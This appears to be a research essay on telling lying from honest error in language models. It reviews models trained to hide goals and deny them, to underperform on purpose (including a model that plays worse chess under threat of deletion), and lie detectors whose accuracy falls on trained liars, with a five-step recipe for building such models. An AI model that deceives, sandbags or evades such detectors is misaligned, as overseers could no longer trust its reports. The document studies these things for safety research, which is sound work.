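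They credit this example to *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023), although the cue in that experiment was a label for the speaker. The researchers finetuned GPT-3 and two Llama models on short dialogues in which "Assistant 1" always answered correctly and "Assistant 2" always answered wrongly. They used only questions that the model could already answer, training on 2,579 and holding back 1,109. On the held-back questions, the finetuned models reliably gave wrong answers when the prompt ended with "Assistant 2" and mostly correct ones when it ended with "Assistant 1".

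Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to lie without losing their knowledge. The correct answers the models gave as Assistant 1 are good evidence that the knowledge survived. The wrong answers are weaker evidence, because a model can answer an open-ended question wrongly without knowing the right answer. The models' errors were nearly always plausible. For example, when asked who developed Windows 95, they named a company. Doing so requires understanding the question, but not knowing that the answer is Microsoft.

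The fact that a model still knows the correct answer also doesn't prove that it believes that answer while speaking as Assistant 2. Smith and colleagues point out that training might instead lead the model to treat the cue as changing which answer is right. Similarly, a cook who gives the temperature for a cake as 350 in Chicago and 180 in Paris isn't lying in either city, because the first answer is in Fahrenheit and the second is in Celsius.

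The models' behaviour under questioning also suggests a trained response, since they consistently affirmed their false answers only when their training included examples of doing so. When asked follow-up questions such as "Are you sure about that?", a GPT-3 model trained on single questions and answers affirmed its false answers 47% of the time. Another version, whose training dialogues also included a follow-up question and a reply affirming the false answer, did so every time.

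Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector that needs no access to activations. After a suspected lie, they ask the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to it, some of them nonsensical, and a small classifier scores the pattern of replies. They fitted the classifier to GPT-3.5 prompted to lie, and it also separated lies from honest answers in the finetuned GPT-3 models, with AUROCs between 0.94 and 1. When they replaced a truthful model's answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying, so it wasn't simply detecting false statements. Its score did closely follow how likely the model was to answer falsely again. The detector therefore seems to pick up a general tendency to give false answers, which could come from an automatic response to the label "Assistant 2" as easily as from a wish to mislead.

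The same doubt applies to the "Sleeper Agents" models, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2024. These models behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt, and then they write insecure code or insult the user. In a follow-up, researchers at Anthropic fitted simple probes to the models' activations on a generic question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" in one case and "no" in the other. The probes used no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour, yet they identified the prompts that would cause the bad behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99.

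Smith and colleagues cite this work when they ask whether the models are acting strategically or from a conditioned reflex. A reflex would be expected to produce a prominent internal switch, but a deliberate plan might produce one too, so the probes don't settle the question. It is also unclear what false belief the models are supposed to cause. An insult needn't assert anything false, so any deception would have to come from how safe the models seem without the trigger.

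### Whether a known belief helps

A researcher might avoid this guesswork by choosing a belief in advance, finetuning a model to hold it, and then training the model to deny it. Smith and colleagues were optimistic about finetuned models when they began their project, but later concluded that the original problems remain.

Ordinary finetuning on example replies directly shapes what a model does, but it may not change what the model believes. Training a model to lie more often could therefore make it lie by reflex more often without making it plan to deceive more often. Implanted beliefs need the same tests as any other belief, because Slocum and colleagues showed that synthetic document finetuning works for some claims and fails for others.

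Training the model to deny the belief then interferes with those tests. A model that confesses when asked is too easy to catch to be a useful test case, but after this training, asking the model directly no longer reveals whether it holds the belief. Smith and colleagues see some promise in choosing beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts. For instance, a model's belief that its user is a woman can influence its advice even if it never states that belief. They add that such a model might still be playing a role.

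### Seven earlier families of models

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available models that other researchers had trained to hide something. In most families, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

The makers of three families of models checked only that the intended behaviour appeared. Models in the first family imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. The second, built for a game in which auditors look for hidden abilities, includes models that also underperform unless they receive a password. Its makers wrote that these models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). The third, AuditBench, covers 14 hidden behaviours, and its models were trained not to confess to them.

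Other teams had offered evidence that a learned habit could also explain. The Taboo models give hints about a secret word that never appears in their training text, which suggests that they have worked the word out. Models in another family follow an encoded instruction while denying that they can decode it. The Soft-Trigger models underperform when the prompt contains any of a group of related phrases, including some that were not in their training data. Cooney and colleagues reply that all these models may have learned only to associate certain inputs with certain outputs. For example, the Soft-Trigger models may have learned to treat the whole group of phrases as a cue.

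The strongest case was a family of models trained to assume that the user was male or female and to deny knowing the user's gender. Its makers had tested the models on questions where gender was relevant but the question didn't ask about it. Even so, when Cooney and colleagues ran new tests of this kind, the original "female" model assumed the user was male 23% of the time. A later "male" model from another team assumed the user was male 49% of the time.

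This makes both good and bad results from lie detectors hard to interpret, because when a detector flags nothing, the model may not be lying. None of this proves, however, that the earlier models lacked the relevant beliefs.

Researchers also built many of these models on Llama 3.3 70B, which is poor at describing itself. Before any special training, it confessed to four of the AuditBench behaviours on 17.5 to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. One version, trained to exploit flaws in how a reward is calculated, said it had a hidden objective, denied having a secret objective, and said it had a secret objective to take over the world. When a model like this gives a false answer about itself, confusion explains the answer as well as lying does.

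### Building a liar that keeps its belief

Cooney and colleagues then trained their own models, choosing ones that reason before they answer so that any hidden belief could appear in the chain of thought. Their procedure had five steps:

1. The researchers write a system prompt that describes the hidden behaviour, when the model should show it, and how it should respond when asked about it.
2. Another language model writes about 2,000 questions. Some call for the behaviour, and others are borderline cases that clarify when it applies. The researchers add general-knowledge questions that the model should answer normally.
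3. The original model answers the questions with the system prompt in place.
4. GPT-5.5 makes small edits to the reasoning and replies so that they fit the intended behaviour more consistently.
5. The researchers remove the system prompt and finetune the original model on the edited conversations.

They used this procedure to train seven hidden behaviours: assuming the user is a woman, assuming the user is a man, deliberately getting mathematics questions wrong in English but not in other languages, inventing citations about AI safety, promoting the model itself, steering users away from harming animals, and praising the work of anyone who seems to be a researcher at Anthropic. They trained each behaviour into Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and kept 13 of the 14 resulting models because one did not lie consistently enough.

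The female-user model chooses feminine verb forms in its French translations, but when a user asks, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender. That reply is arguably accurate, because training gave the model an assumption but no evidence about any particular user. The model is still lying in the sense that matters here, because its statement contradicts what it believes, as Ibbieta's did when he sent the guards to the cemetery.

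Since the finetuning also shaped the models' reasoning, their behaviour on unfamiliar tasks is better evidence of what they believe than their reasoning is. The gender models built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the intended belief in 60% of new tasks on average, and those built on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. On 94% of new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming. The new problems included a calculation disguised as a hedge fund interview puzzle. A model can often answer such questions acceptably without using the belief, so even a model that holds it shouldn't be expected to score 100%.

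These results support the claim that the models knowingly say false things, but not that they deceive as a poker player does. Cooney and colleagues use a definition of lying that doesn't require an intention to deceive, and most of their system prompts present denial simply as a policy. The animal-welfare prompt also gives the model a reason that concerns its audience: users who learned of its aim would stop using it, and it could then do less for animals. The mathematics model is supposed to admit the truth to anyone who asks in Spanish, on the grounds that such a person is trustworthy. Training supplied both the cue and the reason, so the admission need not reflect the model's own judgement of the listener. A researcher could test the animal-welfare model by telling it that the user shares its aim and would welcome an admission. If it still denied the aim, its stated reason would not be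 producing the denial.

### How detection fell

To compare lying on instruction with trained lying, Cooney and colleagues first told 31 models to lie or be honest about general-knowledge questions the models could answer correctly. They tried four lie detectors. One is a language-model judge that reads the whole conversation, including the chain of thought, and rates its confidence that the model lied. The other three use activations or the probabilities of particular answers.

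The detectors are scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so random guessing would score 0.5. More capable models were generally easier to catch when they lied on instruction, but the detectors other than the judge did much worse on the models trained to lie.

| Detector | What it uses | Lying on instruction (median) | Trained lying (median) |
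|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations while the model gives its answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the fall comes from the detectors' thresholds, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75 for the Apollo probe and from 0.87 to 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Both probes still tended to score lies above honest answers, but not reliably.

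The lies also differed in subject, since the models in the instructed tests lied about trivia and the trained models lied about themselves. To separate this difference from the effect of training, the researchers gave the original Qwen 3.5 27B the gender system prompts without finetuning it. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were already close to chance on this prompted version, at 0.50 and 0.51, so finetuning can't be the main reason they failed on the gender models. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so finetuning does seem to have caused its lower score on the gender models.

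It makes sense that the unrelated questions failed if the method detects a general tendency to answer falsely, as the work of Pacchiardi and colleagues suggests. The Assistant 2 models were wrong about everything, but there is no reason to expect unusual answers about Venezuela from a model that conceals only its assumption about the user's gender.

The judge did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, but the choice of test cases helped it. The researchers kept a conversation only if the reasoning clearly contained the hidden belief, so the judge had to find something they had already found in the same text. Verifying beliefs this way favours detectors that read the text used for the verification.

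Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors might still be useful as one source of evidence among several, but the detectors are far from supporting a claim such as "there is a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has a certain goal." The trained models may retain traces of the system prompts used to create them, and lies that arise in other ways might look different. Models also lie in some situations without such training, as researchers at Anthropic found when they elicited lies in 12 settings.

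### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results from probes on many of the same models. They used the seven built on Qwen 3.6 27B and added their Bird Labs model, which promotes a fictional company to business customers and hides this goal. They asked each model about its own hidden goal and about the goals of the others. If the Bird Labs model and the citation model both deny that they secretly promote Bird Labs, only the Bird Labs model is lying, even if their words are identical.

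No one could identify the lie from the reply alone. The researchers also removed the chain of thought before applying their probe. In one comparison, between two models that denied the same goal, the probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

The probe's training set contained 163,016 conversations about other things. In these, something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact shows whether the assistant's statement is false, as when an assistant misreports what a tool returned. The probe therefore had to generalize from falsehoods that can be checked this way to statements that are lies only because the model believes otherwise.

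In a comparison between two models, the probe might be detecting some other difference between them. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared each model's dishonest denials of its own goal with its honest denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for the mathematics model. The probe could still be recognising subjects that came up in the model's training.

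The Bird Labs model helps answer this objection because it was trained to have the goal only with business customers. One line of the system prompt identifies the customer type, and the model can give both types the same denial. The AUROC was 0.997 for business customers and 0.745 for free users. Neither a difference between models nor the subject of the question can explain that drop. But 0.745 is above chance, so the probe tended to score denials to free users higher than other honest answers, even though the model should have had no goal to hide from them. The probe may partly detect familiarity with the subject, or the model may have kept a trace of the goal with free users.

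The mathematics model is the hardest case. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that when someone simply asks about underperforming, the model may not believe it underperforms. They point out that in its reasoning, the model tends to write "I am trained to" underperform, whereas a gender model reasons that it knows the user is male. When they placed a mathematics question and the model's own wrong answer before the question about its goal, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

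The wrong answer may have reminded the model of its habit, as the researchers propose, but it also put visible evidence of that habit into the conversation, and the probe had learned to use that sort of evidence. Either explanation fits the rise in AUROC for all eight models. Explaining a missed lie by saying that the model was sincere is risky, because a probe could never fail if researchers treated every miss this way. Here they had some independent support, since an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on the mathematics model, with an AUROC of 0.80. A model could also reason about underperforming while it works on a problem without representing itself as an underperformer when the conversation contains no mathematics.

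Other results were less favorable to the probe. The researchers also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "no" and "yes". This simple measure had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, about the same as the probe's 0.908. Although the models denied their goals, the probability they gave to admitting a lie could still be used to detect false denials. At a threshold that flagged no more than 2% of honest answers, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies, but only 5% of the mathematics model's lies.

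The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probe with the Did-You-Lie probe on the seven shared behaviours, and theirs had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. Their probe reads six layers and every word of the final exchange. Simpler single-layer probes trained on the same large collection reached medians of 0.74 to 0.86. The teams also used different questions and training data. Finetuning a model to lie seems to leave a signal that a simple probe detects poorly and a more elaborate one detects better. But both teams selected lies that were visible in the chain of thought, so a better probe doesn't remove the circularity.

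### Signs that the training worked

Training to deceive has succeeded when a model still holds the belief its statement contradicts, uses that belief in other tasks, and denies it when asked. The belief is usually true, as with the concealing model's 350°F. A model that still holds the belief hasn't sincerely changed its mind. Its false statement is also unlikely to be a reflex if it uses the belief in tasks that training never covered, because a fixed reply wouldn't help with them. Without the denial, the model might say something false in one setting but correct it as soon as anyone asked.

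| Model | Retains the belief | Uses it elsewhere | Denies it when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking as "Assistant 2" | Unclear: it gives correct answers as "Assistant 1" | Little evidence beyond the choice of wrong answers | Stands by false answers about half the time, or always if trained to |
| Assumes the user's gender | Yes, according to its reasoning | In 60 to 78% of new tasks | Yes |
| Underperforms in mathematics | Yes in its reasoning, but unclear in its activations | Reasons about it on 94% of new problems | Yes, though its training makes an exception for Spanish |
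| Bird Labs, with business customers | Yes, according to its reasoning and activations | Recommended the company in 158 of 159 answers about computer chips | In 92 of 92 interrogations |
| Bird Labs, with free users | Little sign of it | Never recommended the company in 159 answers | In 90 of 90 interrogations, apparently honestly |

In both Bird Labs rows, the model denied the goal every time to both kinds of customer, so a denial by itself is weak evidence. In the oven example, a researcher could show that the model lies if it told users 450°F, set a real oven to 350°F, and said it knew of no other figure. To show that it bluffs, the researcher would also have to change what the user already believes and find that the model changes what it says to match.

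## Whether the difference survives when a model knows better

The document-trained model and the concealing model give users the same wrong temperature, yet most people would call the first mistaken and the second a liar. An argument with three premises supports this judgement:

1. Training on false content makes a model believe that content.
2. A speaker who asserts what it believes is not lying.
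3. Training to deceive makes a model assert what it does not believe.

If all three are true, a model makes honest mistakes when it was trained on false content and lies when it was trained to deceive. Anyone who knew how a developer trained a model would then know which it was doing.

The premise that false content changes belief is the weakest, because a model can learn to repeat a falsehood without believing it. Suppose a *disbelieving model* learned in pre-training that cakes bake at 350°F, and its developer then finetuned it on answers in which the assistant recommended 450°F. The model now tells users 450°F but still uses 350°F when it plans a bakery. It has a view about baking, which the drilled model lacks, but it was never rewarded for changing what users believe, as the concealing model was.

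### False answers from models that know the truth

Several laboratory models resemble the disbelieving model. The Llama model that learned a false law of gravity could still identify the law as an error in someone else's text. Sturgeon and colleagues finetuned models on a historical character's answers, and the models spoke as the character with little change in what they represented as true.

Some widely used models also seem to know better than they say. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models whose Chinese developers train them to censor politically sensitive subjects. When asked about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, for example, Qwen3 models often say false things but occasionally answer correctly. The researchers assembled 90 such questions and took more than 1,500 relevant facts from an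 uncensored model's answers. They then tried various ways of getting the censored models to state those facts.

For the smaller of the two main models, the most effective method was finetuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. Over ten answers to each question, the original model revealed 26% of the facts and the finetuned model revealed 73%. The finetuning text contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the model must already have known the additional facts. Because the researchers chose questions that often drew false answers, these figures don't measure how often the models say false things in general.

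The censored models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, the model judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as the uncensored model did. Asking the models to confess worked less well, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

Hollinsworth and colleagues asked six models the same questions and found that their probes separated false answers from true ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. They made this easier by keeping only answers that a judge rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

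These methods might create a different speaker instead of revealing what the censored one believes. One of the most effective prompts asked the model to write the lines of an "Unbiased AI" in a commentary on a censored AI. That persona might have beliefs that the ordinary assistant lacks, just as the Bird Labs model seemed to have a goal only with business customers. This concern applies less to the classification results, because the model had no unbiased character to play when it judged the answers.

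These results don't show how the developers produced the censorship. They might have finetuned the models on false answers, rewarded approved answers, or done both. If they used false answers, training on false content changed what these models say without fully changing what they believe.

The premise about training to deceive has exceptions too. Such training may produce only a fixed response to a cue, as it may have done with "Assistant 2", or it may change the belief itself, as in the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues feared. So the type of training is useful but inconclusive evidence of whether a model believes what it says.

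### How often models contradict their own answers

Models also contradict their beliefs without special finetuning. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings designed to draw out lies. As in MASK, which supplied some of the scenarios, they treated an answer given under pressure as a possible lie if it conflicted with the model's neutral answer. They also asked questions such as "Are you sure?" to see whether the models would stand by their answers.

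In one setting, the system prompt told the model that it would be shut down and deleted if its chess rating rose above 1,200. The model chose a worse move than it did when the prompt described it as a strong player. When the user asked whether this was the best move available, the model repeated its choice.

The overall lie rate was 20.1% for Qwen3-235B, 23.8% for Qwen3-80B, 25.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 41.7% for GPT-OSS-120B. The larger model lied less in the Qwen family and more in the GPT-OSS family. The setting mattered more than the size of the model. Every model lied in over 76% of cases when it had an incentive to underperform or deny an ability, but in under about 32% when the incentive was to agree with a user's mistake. The overall rates therefore depend heavily on the mix of settings, and are weak evidence of how often these models lie in ordinary use.

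The researchers also had trouble deciding what to count. They first relied on simple signs, such as a drop in performance under pressure, and then had GPT-5 review each case with the background information. The review changed about a quarter of the labels, many of them for agreement with users, where an answer may vary at random and happen to match the user's opinion. In samples of ten, GPT-5 agreed with a human reviewer on 80% of factual lies and 70% of misleading explanations. The researchers also told GPT-5 to count omissions, evasions and half-truths as lies, so the rates may include answers that state nothing the model knows to be false. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

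Models finetuned to detect these lies did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. The paper offers three possible explanations, each of which also gives a reason to doubt that some of the labelled lies were actually lies.

The model may have no access to its own reasons. In one setting, the prompt contained worked examples in which a star marked the correct answer. When a later question had a star beside a wrong answer, the model chose that answer and defended it with an argument about the subject that never mentioned the star. If the process that wrote the argument had no information about the star's influence, the model was inventing a reason rather than hiding one. If a user asked the disbelieving model why it recommends 450°F, it might likewise say that high heat gives a better crust, because it has no accessible record that finetuning caused the answer.

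The false answer may be a *reflex*, the kind of conditioned response that Smith and colleagues compare to an opossum playing dead. A model with little confidence in an answer may drop it because of how the question is worded, without trying to mislead. In the setting that tested whether models judge a message differently when told they wrote it, the labels were unstable in 46% of cases.

Finally, the *context may change what the model believes*. A model playing a company's press officer may believe the company's account of a product recall while it is in that role. Its answer would then contradict the one it gives in a neutral context, but not what it believes at the time.

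If a model stands by its answer when the user asks again, that rules out only some of these explanations. Random variation would often disappear, but a reflex or a changed belief could persist. The largest Qwen model offers some further evidence that it knew its answers were false, because it could identify its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked. But it could also read the conversation, including the pressure to lie, so it may have worked out only afterwards that the answer was false.

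### Playing a part and changing one's mind

Smith and colleagues discuss a role-play scenario from MASK in which the model is a secret service agent and the president asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach in a scene that described the agent's posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the researchers doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, since it seems to have treated the prompt as a request for fiction.

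In one test, several Google models judged whether MASK prompts were likely to occur in real use. Most of the models found most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than a set of real prompts. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI researcher. But the question itself may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts were, so the model may not have thought about this while playing the agent.

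As with the comic cook, the excuse of role-play works only if the audience knows about the performance. A model that takes a real user for a character in a story doesn't intend to deceive a real person, but its answer is still unsafe, because the user may end up with a false belief about a drug recall. The excuse is weaker for the disbelieving model, because its users ask the ordinary assistant plain questions and neither side has set up a fiction.

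Playing a character also doesn't usually erase what the model knows. Many probes fail on characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther. But von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe that separated true answers from false ones across 15 such characters, with an average AUROC of 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B. The ordinary assistant's view of the facts was therefore still detectable when the prompt called for a character who rejected them.

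Other prompts do seem to change belief. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. But after a MASK scenario, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always led it to identify itself as Gemini. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen, which suggests that it wasn't just following its system prompt strictly. A model that can't check which model it is can reasonably treat a plausible statement about its identity as evidence. If Gemini believed the prompt, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake, even though it contradicted what Gemini would say without the prompt.

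The same defence is available for the disbelieving model. Perhaps it sincerely believes the cake should bake at 450°F when it advises users and at 350°F when it plans a bakery, so it never contradicts what it believes at the time. A tester could check this by asking the model, in the same conversation where it recommends 450°F, how long the oven will take to heat up for the cake. If the model calculates the time for 350°F, the two beliefs don't belong to separate contexts, and the defence fails. If it calculates the time for 450°F, it may have changed its belief for the length of the conversation, or it may be keeping its answers consistent with a recommendation it doesn't believe.

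### Speaking against one's own mind

The premise that nobody lies by asserting what they believe also faces an apparent counterexample. Pepp's *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think is False* describes a British professor whose hiring decisions show that she unconsciously believes British degrees are superior. When she considers the evidence, she judges that foreign degrees are just as good. Hoping to prevent funding cuts, she tells a newspaper that British universities are the best in the world. She seems to be lying, although in one sense she believes what she says.

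This case matters for models because researchers usually give more weight to what a model does than to what it says. The professor's actions reveal one belief and her conscious judgement another, and her lie contradicts only the judgement. A model could be similarly divided if its chain of thought concluded that 350°F was correct while its bakery plans all used 450°F. If it then told a user 450°F, its behaviour elsewhere would suggest that it was sincere, but its reasoning at the time would suggest that it was lying. Some philosophers would reply that if we are unsure what the professor believes, we should be equally unsure whether she lies.

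A person can also contradict their own belief without being untruthful. Pepp imagines an anxious dinner host who knows that his guest Isaac is a vegetarian. The host notices that nobody has passed Isaac the steak and says, "Isaac might like some meat." He may even be thinking of Isaac as a vegetarian as he speaks, but he is too flustered to connect the thought with the remark. Pepp concludes that a speaker who contradicts a belief is untruthful only if the thinking is connected with the act of speaking.

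A truth probe could miss this distinction. If the probe scored 450°F as false while the disbelieving model recommended that temperature, this would show that the model had the relevant information, but not that the information affected its answer. Like the host, the model might have the right belief without using it.

Two further cases show that a speaker's belief about her own statement doesn't settle whether she is lying either. In the first, a jewel thief wrongly thinks her interrogators have given her a truth serum that makes true statements seem false to the speaker. She tries to name a wrong hiding place but expects that she has probably revealed the right one. Pepp still counts her statement as a lie. In the second, a witness wrongly thinks the thieves have given her a liar serum that will make her say false things however hard she tries not to. She does her best to tell the police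 how many people were in the getaway car. She is being truthful, although she believes what she says is false.

The witness resembles a model whose developer has warned it that some of its beliefs are false and were implanted. If a user asks what temperature to bake a cake at, the model might say 450°F because that is the best answer it can find, even though it expects the answer to be wrong. It should mention its doubt, since omitting it could mislead the user. But it isn't lying if it is trying to give the right temperature. A definition of lying based only on whether the model considers its statement false would wrongly count this answer as a lie.

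### Aiming at falsity and accepting it

Pepp also separates two kinds of untruthful speech. In one, the speaker *aims at falsity*. Someone hiding a friend from the guards wants to name any place where the friend is not, and fails if the friend turns out to be there. In the other, the speaker *accepts falsity*. A boaster who claims to have earned a PhD at ten to impress people knows the claim is false but would be delighted if it were true.

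One can tell them apart by asking whether the speaker would change the statement on learning that it was true. Pepp takes this idea from the philosopher Michael Bratman's example of a marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down her shoes. The runner doesn't check the soles and adjust her stride if they look too new, so wearing them down isn't part of her aim.

A model finetuned to say 450°F is closer to accepting a false claim than to aiming at falsity, if either description fits. Its training favoured a particular figure, which would have earned the same low loss if it had been correct. By contrast, the wrong answers that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used to make models misaligned had little in common except that they were wrong, so a model could best predict new ones by working out the truth and avoiding it. That comes closer to aiming at falsity, even though nobody rewarded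 the model for misleading a listener.

Experiments on models told to lie illustrate what such avoidance involves. *Can LLMs Lie?* describes asking Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia. Just before the reply began, the model's middle layers favoured false answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The researchers then switched off the 12 attention heads, out of 1,024, on which the lying most depended. Attention heads are small components that move information between words. Without those 12, the model's lies fell to about the rate of its ordinary errors. The correct answers had evidently remained available, and a small part of the network was keeping them out of the reply.

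The disbelieving model may not need any such mechanism. It can produce "450°F" from the question alone, without using its belief about cakes. In that case, even saying that the model "accepts" falsity would be too strong, because the boaster at least notices that his claim is false. Switching off attention heads in such a model could help show whether it suppresses the correct figure or just doesn't use it.

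A speaker who accepts falsity may still be trying to deceive. The boaster is, because he wants people to believe him. Pepp contrasts him with a runner who trained all year to run a mile in under five minutes, finished in 5:25 in front of his friends, and tells them afterwards that he succeeded. The runner knows they know this is false, but he is a sore loser and wants to be able to say it. Both men accept falsity, but only the boaster tries to deceive. The concealing model is like the boaster, because its reward depended on users believing the 450°F figure, not on the figure being wrong. The disbelieving model is more like the sore loser, if it notices the falsehood at all.

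### Three views of the disbelieving model

On what can be called the *knowing-falsehood view*, a model that disbelieves its own answer is lying, however it learned to give that answer. A boy whose parents taught him to tell callers they are out when they are home is lying when he says it, even if he says it from habit and has never wondered why. His upbringing explains the lie but does not make it a mistake. Likewise, the user asked the assistant for the right temperature and received one that the assistant treats as wrong.

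This view is also practical because testers don't have to establish what a model intends. That is partly why Hollinsworth and colleagues chose to detect knowing falsehoods. They applied their probes to agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's readings for "yes" and "no". Their best result was an AUROC of 0.987. A detector that ignores intention can therefore catch behaviour that safety testers care about, although it would miss a misleading truth like Mary's.

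The dinner host case is the main difficulty for the knowing-falsehood view. If a contrary belief stored anywhere in the model were enough to make a statement a lie, every slip and reflex would be one. A more defensible version would require the belief to be active in the conversation and to have some influence on what the model says or avoids saying. It would also require the model to offer the statement as its own view, which excludes open role-play. The disbelieving model would meet these conditions if, for example, it privately noted that 350°F was correct and then said 450°F anyway, but not if the answer were only a reflex.

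The *intention view* is that a model doesn't deceive anyone unless it tries to mislead them. For example, a user told Gemma 3 27B that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help them build a biological weapon, and asked it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. It knowingly gave a false answer, but it probably wasn't trying to fool the user, since it explained what it was doing.

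Shkolnikov makes the same point with a thought experiment about a program that has no beliefs. The program flips one coin to decide whether it "will" or "will not" trade on inside information, and another to decide whether it "will" or "will not" admit this. A quarter of the time, it outputs that it will trade and conceal the fact. This output looks like a plan to deceive, but the program did not select concealment for its effect on anyone. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, argues more generally that definitions based only on behaviour do not consistently separate deception from error. They also give researchers no guidance about what to look for inside a model.

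*A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) challenges the intention view by applying biologists' idea of unintentional deception to humans. It proposes that behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, so a person can be deceived, and not just misled by accident, even if nobody meant to deceive him.

If deception depends on function rather than intention, whether the disbelieving model deceives depends on why it was trained to give its false answer. A developer who chose the false answers to ruin users' cakes gave the model's reply the function of misleading, as a hunter does with a wooden decoy. The reply would not have that function if the developer had copied the answers from a carelessly written website. Two identical models could then differ in whether they deceive, which seems an odd thing to say about the models, though it makes sense as a claim about their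 developers. Someone who holds the intention view can say that the malicious developer deceives the users and the model is the instrument.

Some philosophers doubt that language models can form intentions about other people's beliefs. If they are right, no model would deceive on the intention view. The working sense of intention requires only that a model adjust what it says according to its effect on the listener, and experiments can look for this.

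On the *training-only view*, training a model on false content differs from training it to deceive only in method, and the model's statements don't show which method was used. If a model knows that cakes bake at 350°F but tells a user 450°F, the user can't tell whether it learned to do so from example answers or from rewards. Conversely, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training on the same false claim can lead a model to believe or disbelieve it, depending on how the training answers present it. A developer should therefore record how it trained a model, but shouldn't treat the record as proof of whether the model is honest.

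An experiment by Shkolnikov provides some support for separating the origin of a strategy from its use. Someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive the audience using a strategy that the script's author devised. In the experiment, two models played an automated trader that had made a trade using inside information. Some prompts gave the trader a reason to hide this, and others also told it how. Adding the instructions increased the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Gemma 4 26B and 24 points in Qwen 3.6 27B. The models were thus much more inclined to use a strategy they were given than to arrive at the same one from the motive alone. But pre-training could have supplied the strategy even without the instructions, so we can't tell from behaviour alone where it came from.

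The training-only view goes too far in denying any difference between the resulting statements. A model that has come to believe false documents is sincere when it repeats their claims, unlike a model that says the same thing while concealing what it believes. Two models that both know better may still differ in what they would do next, because rewarding a model for fooling users gives it a reason to learn to respond to doubt, while training it on fixed answers does not. The view is most plausible when both methods leave a model that has the correct belief, gives the false answer and has no interest in the listener.

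The other two views are compatible, because lying and deceiving are different acts. If the model's disbelief is active when it speaks, it lies under any definition that doesn't require an intention to deceive. Carson's student lies in the same way when he denies cheating to a dean who already knows he cheated. The model still doesn't deceive in the narrower sense, because it isn't trying to change anyone's mind.

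### Tests that could tell the cases apart

Changing what the listener believes helps to tell a bluff from a habit, and Shkolnikov applied this test to the automated trader. Its manager, Amy, asked whether it had received non-public information before an announcement. In one version of the prompt she already knew, and in the other she had no other source. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This is evidence that the listener's knowledge can affect a model's preference for a false answer.

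The size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones, so a test that used one framing could suggest a large effect or almost none. The trader's stated goal also explained less than one might expect, because telling it to maximise returns made concealment more likely even when concealment would have lost money. This part of the experiment was exploratory.

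One test is to change the situation so that the false claim becomes true. Suppose a user explains that her oven dial reads 100 degrees too high, so that it shows 450°F when the oven is at 350°F, and asks where to set it for a cake. The right answer is now 450°F. A model that sincerely believes cakes need 450°F should tell her to set the dial to 550°F. A model that aims only to say "450°F", or says it by reflex, should repeat it and be right. A model that aims to say false things should avoid answering 450°F. The concealing model should say 550°F, because any other answer would undermine the belief it has been rewarded for creating. This test separates the document-trained model from the disbelieving one, but not from a skilled deceiver.

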